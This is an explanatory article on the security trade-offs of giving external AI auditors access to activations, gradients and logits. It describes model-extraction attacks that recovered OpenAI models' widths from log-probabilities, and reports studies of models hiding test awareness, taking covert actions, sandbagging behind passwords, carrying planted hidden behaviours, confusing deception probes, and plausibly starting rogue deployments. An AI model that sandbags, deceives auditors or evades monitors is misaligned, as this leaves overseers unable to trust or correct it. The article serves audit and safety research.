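# Does giving auditors access to a model's activations put its weights and training data at risk?

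## What auditors can be given, and what could leak

An external audit of an AI model is an examination by people who do not work for the company that built it. The companies that build the most capable language models now arrange such audits for many of their releases. Some auditors are independent research organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, and others are government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute examined 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI.

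Most of these auditors have worked roughly as customers do, sending the model text and reading what comes back. Many now want to see the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer, since a dangerous ability or a hidden flaw may not show in the answers themselves. Developers have a reason to hesitate, because someone who sees enough of these numbers might be able to rebuild part of a model that was very expensive to train, or recover text it was trained on. The risk depends a good deal on which numbers the auditor sees.

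### From a prompt to an answer

A language model continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. RAND, an American research organisation, estimates in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that three words take about four tokens. An example of a text to continue is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which researchers at Anthropic gave to the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in work published on the Transformer Circuits Thread in March 2025.

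Software splits the prompt into tokens and looks up each one's number in a fixed vocabulary. The model's first step, the embedding, swaps that number for a vector, which is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. As *The Life of a Token* (2026) describes, they keep the same length all the way up while the values in them change, because each layer works in more of the context. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule for a single layer:

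vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention term + feed-forward term

The attention term adds information from earlier tokens, so the vector at "is" depends on "Dallas" and "capital". The feed-forward term processes each position separately.

The activations are the numbers in these vectors and the intermediate numbers that each layer computes. Researchers can interpret some of them. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of the Anthropic team's work, reports that in the Dallas case the team found an internal representation of Texas, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. From there the model went on to "Austin".

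After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix. The result is a list of logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The score is high for "Austin", lower for "Houston" and very low for "banana". A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Some companies have shown outsiders log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of these probabilities. A log-probability equals the logit minus an amount that is the same for every token, so a complete list of log-probabilities is nearly as informative as the logits. A list that covers only the few most likely tokens is much less informative.

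The weights are the learned numbers used at each of these steps, from the embedding to the final matrix. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every prompt, while the model computes new activations and logits each time. A set of activations is a record of one computation, but anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture (how the layers fit together) can run the model.

Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model that Meta lets anyone download, has 32 layers, a vector of 4,096 numbers at each, and about 8 billion weights, according to the research notes *Algorithms in a real LLM*. One token therefore produces about 131,000 activations, counting only the main vector after each layer, or about one for every 60,000 weights. An auditor who ran a short novel through the model would collect about as many activations as there are weights. The risk to the weights depends on whether anyone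 can work backwards to them from the activations, rather than on how many activations the auditor has.

### Gradients with respect to inputs and to weights

A gradient is a list of numbers, each measuring how much a result would change if one of the quantities it depends on changed slightly. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes gradients as the "sensitivity of outputs to changes in inputs or parameters". This description covers two rather different kinds of gradient, one for changes in the inputs and one for changes in the parameters.

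A gradient with respect to the inputs measures how the score for "Austin" would change if the vector for "Dallas" were slightly different and the weights stayed fixed. In Llama-3.1-8B, this gradient has 4,096 numbers for each token of the prompt. Auditors use such gradients to find which parts of a prompt most affect an answer and to search for prompts that break a model's safeguards.

A gradient with respect to the weights measures how the model's error on a fixed text would change if each weight moved. It has one number per weight, 8 billion for the same model, so it is as large as the model itself. Training consists largely of computing these gradients and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. Fine-tuning is a further, smaller round of training on chosen examples, and an auditor can order a fine-tuning run without seeing the gradients it uses.

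Input gradients and weight gradients could leak different things. Suppose a model has a single weight *w* and computes its output as *w* × *x*, where *x* is the input. The gradient of the output with respect to the input is *w*, and the gradient with respect to the weight is *x*. Real networks have billions of weights in dozens of layers, with non-linear steps in between, so their gradients are not this simple. But the example shows why people worry that input gradients might expose weights and that weight gradients might expose text.

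### Levels of access

The usual names for levels of auditor access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) adapted them to AI. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as logits or selected activations. White-box access adds the rest, including all activations, gradients and fine-tuning. The paper also coined two terms. "De facto white-box access" lets the auditor run any analysis on the model indirectly, without being able to copy the weights. "Outside-the-box access" covers documents and data about the model, such as source code, training data and the developer's own test results.

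In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) developed these ideas into a more specific set of options, because the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits its signatories to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the word. They list methods of access under the black-, grey- and white-box headings, then propose three overall levels, AL1 to AL3. The table below compares the two schemes.

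| Heading in Charnock and colleagues' list | What the auditor can do | Level at which it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Query the model before release; query versions saved during training, or a version without safety training; read the model's raw written-out reasoning; switch safety filters on and off | AL1 |
| Grey-box | Fine-tune on the auditor's own data; change how the model picks tokens; see log-probabilities; see the responses of safety filters | AL2 |
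| Grey-box | See logits; see input embeddings and inner activations | Missing from AL2; full access at AL3 |
| White-box | View and change activations; use gradients and logits in full; fine-tune towards a goal of the auditor's choosing; test the safety filters separately | AL3 |

At each level, the auditor also gets information and time. At AL1 the auditor learns, for instance, which topics the developer kept out of the training data and what standing instructions the model receives. At AL3 the developer adds a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and the thresholds at which filters trigger. AL1 and AL2 allow at least 20 business days, and AL3 allows more. In practice, however, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had at most a week. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a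 closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private.

The third row of the table is confusing. The list includes logits and inner activations under grey-box access, but AL2, which is supposed to be the grey-box level, excludes them. So an auditor with "grey-box access" may or may not be able to see activations.

Other authors define the access levels differently. Hurel and colleagues borrow the labels AL1 to AL3, but they put selected activations in AL2 and move the model's raw reasoning there from AL1. More importantly, they define white-box access as including the weights, the architecture and the training data, whereas Charnock and colleagues list activations, gradients and custom fine-tuning, but no copy of the weights. When Hurel and colleagues rate read access to a model's internals as a high risk for theft, they are rating weights and activations together, and the mechanism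 they cite is the direct copying of weights. Their rating therefore can't be used to judge the risk of giving access to activations alone.

In Casper and colleagues' comparison of audit techniques, every technique that works with white-box access also works with de facto white-box access, and the auditor loses only the ability to copy the weights. It therefore makes sense to define "white-box" by what the auditor can do (full use of activations, gradients and fine-tuning) and to treat possession of the weights as a separate matter. However, RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, a summary of a meeting of specialists, notes that the field still has no shared working definition of access.

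An auditor who reads design documents could learn something a competitor would pay for, even without seeing any activations. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes a model's weights from the know-how used to make it. Weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, but know-how is spread across code, memos and people's memories, and someone can reveal it in a conversation. It is also valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

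### Four kinds of loss

The words "stolen" and "leaked" can refer to quite different events when applied to a model. The most complete is weight exfiltration, in which someone copies the stored weights out of the developer's control. The thief then has an exact copy of the model and can use it without filters or monitoring. According to RAND, the only other requirements are computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief might be able to infer from the structure of the weights. By RAND's estimate, running a model in 2024 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, compared with reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The size of the weights gives some protection, because those of a leading model fill terabytes and a transfer that large is easier to spot.

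In model extraction, the attacker has no access to the weights file and infers information about the model from what it returns. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines the term to cover information about a model's architecture as well as its weights, so a successful extraction can range from learning the width of a layer to building a stand-in for the whole model. No number of queries can recover an exact copy, because different sets of weights can behave identically. NIST cites work by Jagielski and colleagues showing that even a functionally equivalent model is, in general, computationally prohibitive to extract. Most attackers would therefore get only a fragment, which can't be run but may be a trade secret. A fragment may also help with other attacks, and NIST points out that attackers often use extraction as a step towards attacks that work better with knowledge of a model's internals.

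Distillation produces a different model. The imitator trains a new model on the original's outputs, or on the original's internal signals where those are available. The new model has its own weights, an architecture the imitator chose and some of the original's abilities. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled its models through large-scale automated querying. According to Hurel and colleagues, OpenAI complained of abuse of the interface it sells to customers and did not allege a break-in. Hurel and colleagues still classify both distillation and the copying of weights as "model theft". Copying weights requires access to the file that contains them, while distillation can be done with answers that every customer receives.

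Training-data recovery gives the thief a piece of text the model learned from, or the knowledge that a particular text was in the training set, but not the model itself. NIST calls the second of these membership inference and gives the example of a study of patients with a rare disease, where learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. The defences also differ from those against model theft. Differential privacy, a family of methods that use random noise to limit how much any one record can influence a result, protects training data but, as NIST notes, gives no guarantee against model extraction.

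### Malicious, careless and hacked auditors

An audit can cause one of these losses even when the auditor is honest. Tlaie and Farrell describe a range of scenarios for remote audits, and score each from 1 to 5 on the resources it requires and on how deliberate it is. A rogue contractor who leaks confidential material gets the lowest score for resources and the highest for intent. An evaluator who leaves login details in an unsecured folder scores 2 for intent. In another scenario, outsiders trick evaluators into giving up their passwords. At the far end of the range, a government's hackers break into the systems the audit runs on.

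Malicious auditors are the worst case for extraction and distillation because they can choose their queries to suit the theft, but the developer knows who they are and they have signed a contract. Careless auditors are not trying to reconstruct anything, so they can expose only what they hold, such as saved activations, transcripts, passwords or, if the developer shared them, the weights. In February 2023 Meta sent the weights of its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the whole model ended up on a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure, although someone must have uploaded the model.

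The hacked auditor is in some ways the most troubling of the three. The intruder gains whatever access the auditor had, may be far more skilled, and isn't bound by the auditor's agreements. In August 2025 Google reported that attackers had stolen access tokens belonging to a chatbot made by the software firm Salesloft, and had used them to take large volumes of data from companies that had connected the chatbot to their customer records. Salesloft's good faith did not protect those companies, and vetting an auditor's character does little against this sort of attack. Limiting what the auditor's account can return helps in all three cases, so it matters how much each signal reveals.

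Black-box access is already enough to attempt some of this. Distillation can run on outputs alone, and NIST reports that researchers have developed most membership-inference attacks for settings where the attacker can only send queries. Once a model is on sale, any customer can try the same. The risk to weigh against the benefits of an audit is therefore a difference:

added risk of a signal = risk with black-box access plus the signal − risk with black-box access alone

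The risk has to be assessed separately for logits, activations and each kind of gradient, and for each of the four losses. In each case, the added risk is how much more likely the signal makes the loss, and how much more a thief would obtain, than if the auditor had seen only the model's answers.

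## What seeing inside a model adds to a safety audit

The benefit of a signal, like its risk, is measured against having only the model's answers. It is how much more the same auditor can establish with the signal. Since 2025, several teams have tried to measure this benefit by planting a fault in a model and testing which tools help find it. Their results are mixed. Activations have helped less than the early argument for white-box audits suggested, and fine-tuning has worked fairly well.

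### Why testing from the outside falls short

Casper and colleagues made that early argument in 2024. Several of them worked at Apollo Research, so they had a professional interest in auditors getting more access.

An auditor can try only a tiny sample of the possible prompts, so testing can reveal a dangerous fault but can't show that a model has none. Backdoors are especially hard to find this way. A model with a backdoor has been trained to behave in a certain way only when it meets a trigger, such as an odd phrase, and an auditor who doesn't know the phrase is very unlikely to type it. A developer who knows the tests in advance can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

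Gradients with respect to the input make the search for bad prompts much more efficient, though they work less smoothly for text than for images because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. Such searches still find attacks that people would probably never think of, including strings that look like gibberish. Attackers used this method on an open model to develop some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, without access to the internals of either. So an auditor can sometimes benefit from gradients without access to those of the developer's model.

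Activations could help an auditor show that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare the answers the model gives to self-described conservatives and liberals. With activations, the auditor can train a classifier to work out the user's politics from the model's internal numbers. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model won't tailor its answers.

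The logic is reasonable, but the example is optimistic. A language model's activations carry a lot of information about the text it has just processed, so the classifier will probably succeed whenever users have stated their politics. Its success would prove little about whether the model's answers depend on those politics, because a model can represent a fact without using it. The auditor would have to go back to comparing answers, or change the activations and see whether the answers change.

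Safety training often suppresses a harmful ability without removing it, and Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a few new examples brought such abilities back. An auditor who can fine-tune a model can therefore find out what it might do if its weights leaked or if the developer sold fine-tuning as a service.

Much of this argument was about what the tools could do in principle. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that methods for interpreting a model's internals were imperfect, and that no one had yet worked out how to scale a thorough analysis up to large models.

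### Models that recognise a test

*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), by Apollo Research and the AI auditing institute AVERI, makes a newer argument about evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, an auditor can learn little from its good behaviour about what it will do for customers. Adding more prompts doesn't solve this, because each one is another test.

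Models sometimes mention in their written-out reasoning that they might be being tested. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all did so, according to the companies' own reports. Apollo and OpenAI tested whether this affects behavior by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3 and measuring how often it took covert actions, meaning misconduct that it concealed. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages in which o3 speculated about a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages.

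This experiment is good evidence that evaluation awareness can distort an audit, because the researchers changed the model's reasoning and measured the effect. It's much weaker evidence that auditors need activations, because it required only the ability to read and edit reasoning text. As Apollo Research points out, standard black-box access doesn't allow this, but a developer could allow it without revealing activations.

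The case for giving auditors activations depends on models that recognise a test without saying so in their reasoning. Anthropic looked for this in its model Mythos Preview. It used probes, which are small classifiers that score activations for one property, and built them from contrasting sets of prompts. It also used an activation verbaliser, which describes activations in words. Anthropic found unwritten awareness of a test in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned a test in its reasoning in 0.8%. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have missed most of the cases. In later work with a related tool, the Natural Language Autoencoder, Anthropic found signs of awareness 16% of the time where the model had not mentioned a test.

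These percentages are harder to interpret than the o3 results. Nobody has an independent record of when a model recognises a test, so a probe's score can't be checked against one. A high score could mean that the model has recognised a test, or just that the prompt resembles the test-like prompts used to build the probe.

In an experiment closer to the one on o3, Anthropic suppressed the internal representations linked to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview while the models ran, a technique called steering. Apollo reports "some increase in certain forms of misaligned behavior". This suggests that the representations affect behaviour, though steering can also have side effects.

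Apollo and AVERI conclude that outside evaluators should receive raw reasoning, fine-tuning access, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and intermediate activations. If a developer steers its own models to make them less aware of being evaluated, they want outside evaluators to be able to do the same. They also argue that training can change what a model writes more easily than it can suppress a signal in the activations. This last claim is important, but the evidence for it is not entirely reassuring.

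### Searching for planted behaviours

In an auditing game, researchers plant a fault in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. In a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of the four teams found the hidden objective, which concerned reward hacking (scoring well in training without doing the task as intended), according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Games with human teams are hard to repeat because a team can't play again once it knows the answer. AuditBench uses an AI agent as the auditor so that the same search can run many times with different tools.

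The 56 targets are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The team taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it. It then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method or a harsher one that also penalised confessions.

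The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target and, in most runs, use one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. Each tool got 16 runs on each target.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them used the target's internals. The most successful tool had the target continue raw text outside the usual chat format, with a second AI model supplying a wide variety of texts. Without the second model, it did no better than chat.

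The five white-box tools were less useful. They included activation oracles, which are models that describe activations in words, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that researchers can label. On the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On targets with the harsher training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. On the hardest targets, which had learned from conversations and had the harsher training, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

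Some tools helped much more on particular models than they did on average. One planted behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation, which appeared only when a user raised specific legislation. On one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 run out of 16 using chat alone. That rose to 8 with sparse autoencoders, because they picked out features related to AI governance and the agent followed them up. It rose to 14 with activation oracles, but to 15 with each of two black-box tools. None of the white-box tools helped with the model that gave Anthropic's researchers only good news. On some versions of that model, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 runs out of 16 using a black-box tool that had the target write the user's side of the conversation. This worked because the target kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic.

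The activations apparently did contain useful information. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the specific tests. Its activations produced features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong hint, but the agent asked generic questions about coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap" and think it may narrow as agents improve. A more capable auditor than Haiku 4.5 might get considerably more from the same activations.

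When the team steered models towards honesty, the success rate fell to 22.3%, well below the rate with chat alone. The steered models often admitted to misconduct they had never engaged in, and the agent wasted time on these admissions. This is a reason for some caution about Anthropic's steering results on evaluation awareness, because some of the extra misbehaviour Anthropic saw may also have been a side effect of steering.

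AuditBench is strong evidence that an auditor should try well-designed prompting before asking for access to a model's internals. However, it doesn't test the situation that most worries Apollo, in which a model behaves better during tests. The target models were trained to deny their behaviours when asked, but not to behave differently when tested. Sheshadri and colleagues add that faults planted by a narrow round of fine-tuning may be easier to find than faults that develop gradually in ordinary training. The best "black-box" tools also require more than a chat window, because the auditor must be able to control the format of the prompt, and not every developer will offer that to customers.

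### Detecting a model that hides its abilities

A model sandbags when it performs below its real ability in a test. This is about the worst thing that could happen in an audit of dangerous capabilities, because the model would seem incompetent and therefore safe. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a game to test whether auditors could detect sandbagging. The researchers came from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI.

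A red team of three or four people prepared five models. It trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. Cedar underperformed on a wide range of tasks and Oak only on hacking exercises. The other three models were benign, though the red team gave two of them harmless quirks to cause false alarms. A blue team of similar size then had to decide which models were sandbagging.

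The blue team had the weights throughout the game. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, but it could not train the models or use gradients. It classified one of the five models correctly, fewer than expected from coin tosses. Its report recommended only Cedar for release. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine.

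One tool did point to Cedar. The blue team had trained probes to detect deception, and they gave Cedar high scores on many tasks. But the team couldn't establish what the probes were responding to, so it gave more weight to the transcripts and prompts, which misled it. The team had reason to distrust the probes, because they also gave high scores whenever a model used double negatives, a quirk the red team had planted to produce this effect.

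In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. It trained a model on one correct solution to a task and measured how much the model's overall score improved. A single example may be enough to raise the score of a model that is hiding an ability, but it shouldn't help much if the model lacks that ability. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team's confidence that it was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. The team also stopped suspecting one benign model. But it ran out of time to try the method on the hacking exercises, and it wrongly became less suspicious of Oak. The team's final score was two out of five.

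Later tests showed that training on one example would have raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points. But some benign models also improve after one example, including one that gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions. Taylor and colleagues therefore regard this kind of training as a better way to remove sandbagging than to detect it. Removing it is enough for many audits. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack needs to measure its full ability, but doesn't need to know whether it was sandbagging.

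These results come from one blue team, and both sandbagging models started from the same Llama model. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked abilities may be easier to bring out than abilities a model conceals for its own reasons. So fine-tuning may not work as well in those more worrying cases.

The game also bears on Apollo's claim that activations are harder to suppress through training. The rules barred the red team from training its models specifically to evade probes, because earlier research had shown that this can work, but the red team still found a way to confuse the probes. An auditor's probes are probably most useful when the developer hasn't used them in training, and perhaps hasn't seen them at all.

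### The case for black-box audits

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, ask what access every audit needs at a minimum. They compare four things an auditor might see: the training data, the training procedure, the architecture without its weights, and the finished model. An auditor can establish how a particular model behaves by querying it, but not from its data, procedure or architecture, because the same ones can lead to many different models. They conclude that auditors should always have at least black-box access.

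Cen and Alur also give practical reasons for black-box access. It exposes few trade secrets, and an auditor can use it before release and on situations that haven't yet arisen. Regulators can standardise a black-box test because it works on models with different architectures, whereas a probe reads the activations of one model and generally needs retraining for the next. Their main example is a New York City law that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The law concerns a tool's outputs, and the auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races.

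Their argument has a weak point when applied to current language models. They say a system's answers in a black-box audit are certain to match its behaviour in ordinary use, whereas human recruiters could misreport their preferences to influence the outcome. The o3 experiment suggests that a language model can be closer to the human case than they assumed. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a related doubt about the alignment benchmarks that companies publish, because it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

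Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which someone first decides what to presume and how much evidence should overturn the presumption. The access an auditor needs then depends on the evidence the test requires, and they don't claim that black-box access is always enough. This helps explain their disagreement with Casper and colleagues. If a model is presumed safe until someone finds a fault, one bad answer is enough to overturn the presumption, so black-box access will often suffice. If the developer has to show that a dangerous tendency is absent, good answers can't fully prove it. Access to internals can't prove it yet either. White-box tools missed planted faults in both AuditBench and the sandbagging game, and they also raised false alarms in the sandbagging game.

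### Looking inside the company

Some of the most ambitious outside audits of 2026 relied as much on information about the developer as on signals from the model. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies also shared non-public information, such as how they used these models internally, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). From this, METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge, but judged that they could not have made these deployments very robust. The companies' records of where agents run and what they are allowed to do bear on that question more directly than activations do.

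In 2026, agents from OpenAI were involved in a hacking incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR then called for independent investigations of the most serious cases, with outsiders able to run the models involved and examine their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Without seeing activations, investigators could rerun an agent with small changes to its instructions to learn what triggered the behaviour, and search the training data for anything that might have rewarded it. Activations might help if the agent's reasoning text gave no clue why it acted as it did.

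In October 2026 Apollo listed four claims that a developer should be able to support, in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). All of them concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developer's control:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it while in use inside the company.
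4. The developer would notice subversive reasoning if it occurred.

An auditor would check the first claim mainly against training records and the third against logs. Activations have an obvious role only in checking the second and fourth, where a model might recognise a test or reason in ways its text doesn't show. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a similar mix of evidence from fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing.

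Giving auditors access to the company also risks leaks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that when METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster.

### Which signals the findings needed

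The table below sets out the main findings with the access each one required. "Open model" means that anyone can download the weights.

| Finding | Signal required | Who found it, and on what |
|---|---|---|
| o3 took more covert actions once its reasoning no longer mentioned a test | Reasoning text, with the ability to edit it | Apollo Research with OpenAI, on OpenAI's closed model |
| Mythos Preview showed unwritten awareness of tests in 6.5% of cases | Activations | Anthropic, on its own closed model |
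| Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview misbehaved somewhat more with awareness suppressed | Steering | Anthropic, on its own closed models |
| Varied prompts found planted behaviours in up to 58.0% of runs | None, but control over the prompt format | AuditBench team, mostly from Anthropic and its fellows programme, on an open model |
| Sparse autoencoders helped to reveal a bias against AI regulation | Activations | AuditBench team, on an open model |
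| The logit lens, which turns a middle layer's activations into scores for each token, gave little help | Activations and logits | AuditBench team, on an open model |
| Probes pointed to Cedar's sandbagging | Activations | UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, on an open model |
| One worked example brought out abilities that Cedar was hiding | Fine-tuning | UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, on an open model |
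| Automated searches found prompts that break safeguards and transfer to GPT-4 and Claude 2 | Gradients with respect to inputs | Outside researchers, on open models |
| Internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments | Use of internal models, and company information | METR, on closed models at four companies |

Logits contribute the least. The only tool in the table that uses them helped little and relied mainly on activations. Auditors also use token probabilities for other purposes, including some searches for harmful prompts, but none of the stronger findings here depended on them. Fine-tuning seems to help more relative to what it exposes, since an auditor can order a training run and see only how the model's answers change.

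As the last column shows, every finding that used a closed model's activations came from Anthropic, studying its own models. Outside researchers contributed to the o3 result, but they read the model's reasoning text rather than its activations. When outside researchers did examine activations, they used open models and often worked with people from Anthropic.

This affects how much confidence the public can have in the Mythos Preview figures. Anthropic chose the prompts, built the probes and reported the percentages, and outsiders can't check without the activations whether the probes also give high scores to, say, unusual punctuation. The sandbagging game shows that such mistakes are easy to make and hard to spot. Auditors therefore have a reason to ask for activations even if prompting finds more faults overall, because once a developer cites its model's internals as evidence about safety,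 someone else should be able to repeat the measurement. Apollo Research and AVERI similarly propose that if a developer's own evaluators relied on a form of access, outside evaluators should get something equivalent, unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that an alternative would work as well.

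## What logits reveal about a model's weights

Logits added less than any other signal to the audits described so far, but they have the clearest record of leaking weights from commercial models. In early 2024, two teams used log-probabilities to work out facts about the last layer of OpenAI's models that the company had kept secret. At the time, OpenAI returned log-probabilities to any paying customer, and neither team had special access.

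### Why the scores depend on so few numbers

The matrix that turns a model's final vector into logits has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. A tiny model, for example, might have a vocabulary of five tokens and a final vector of two numbers, *a* and *b*. The table shows this model's matrix and its logits for two prompts, one about Texas and one about France.

| Token | Row of the matrix | Logit | Texas prompt (*a* = 2, *b* = 1) | France prompt (*a* = −1, *b* = 3) |
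|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 3, 1 | 3*a* + *b* | 7 | 0 |
| Houston | 2, 1 | 2*a* + *b* | 5 | 1 |
| Dallas | 1, 1 | *a* + *b* | 3 | 2 |
| Paris | 0, 2 | 2*b* | 2 | 6 |
| banana | −1, 0 | −*a* | −2 | 1 |

The five logits can't vary freely, because the model computes all of them from the same two numbers. For any prompt, the logit for "Dallas" is twice the logit for "Houston" minus the logit for "Austin", and the logit for "banana" is the logit for "Houston" minus the logit for "Austin". These relationships come from the weights in the matrix, so someone who saw enough of the model's logits could learn that its final vector has two numbers and learn how the rows of the matrix relate to one another.

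However, the logits don't completely determine the matrix. If every weight in the first column were twice as large and *a* were always half as large, the logits would be the same. More complicated changes that mix the columns can be offset in the same way. So even with a perfect record of the logits, nobody can tell which of many possible matrices the model uses.

Real models have the same structure on a larger scale. LLaMA 65B, which Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a final vector of 8,192 numbers, so its 32,000 logits vary in at most 8,192 independent directions. Researchers call this the softmax bottleneck, and they first studied it because it limits which probabilities a model can express. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that a complete list of log-probabilities can vary in at most one more direction than the logits. Softmax subtracts the same amount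 from every logit, and that amount changes from prompt to prompt, which adds the extra direction.

### The 2024 experiments on OpenAI's models

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested five models that OpenAI was selling on 1 January 2024. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens, not logits. It also had a setting called logit bias, which let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, for example to ban a word. By combining the two, the team could reconstruct the complete logits for a prompt, except for an unknown constant added to all of them.

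| Model | Width found | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

A model's width is the length of its final vector. The team found the width of all five models but recovered the last layer only for ada and babbage. It didn't recover the last layer of the other three because it wanted to protect their weights, so the costs of doing so are estimates.

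OpenAI, which had approved the experiment in advance, confirmed that all five widths were exactly right and asked the team not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The recovered weights for ada and babbage were off by less than 0.0007 on average, after allowing for the mixing of columns that logits can't determine. For comparison, a randomly initialised matrix was off by about 0.02 in the team's tests on open models. The team then deleted the data. This is unusually good evidence for research on model extraction because OpenAI checked the results.

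The team also tested its method on six open models, where it could read the complete logits directly. For five of them, the estimated width was within one of the true value. For GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, the estimate was 757, apparently because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. Direct access to logits greatly reduced the work. Slightly more than 2,048 complete sets of logits were enough to find the width of the open model Pythia 1.4B, while the team's figure for babbage, which has the same width, is just under 4 million queries.

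Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), at the University of Southern California, independently found the same weakness. For *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they collected nearly 6,000 outputs from a slightly later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in February 2024, for less than $1,000. They measured a width between 4,600 and 4,650 but guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose a power of two and faulty outputs could only have made the model look wider than it was.

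That guess is plausible, but it has weaker support than the results for ada and babbage. Carlini and colleagues knew the confirmed width of an earlier version but had agreed not to publish it. Finlayson and colleagues also suggested that the model used about 7 billion weights for each token, since most known models of that width do. They acknowledged that the total could be much higher if the model was a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of its weights at a time. Charnock and colleagues cite the work on OpenAI's models when they warn that log-probabilities could reveal a model's size and architecture, but that work established only the width, from which the size was inferred.

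### How much of a model the last layer is

The last layer of LLaMA 65B has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million, which is roughly 0.4% of the model. In LLaMA 7B, which has the same vocabulary but a width of 4,096, the last layer is about 1.9% of the model. The share tends to fall as models grow, because the vocabulary doesn't have to grow with them.

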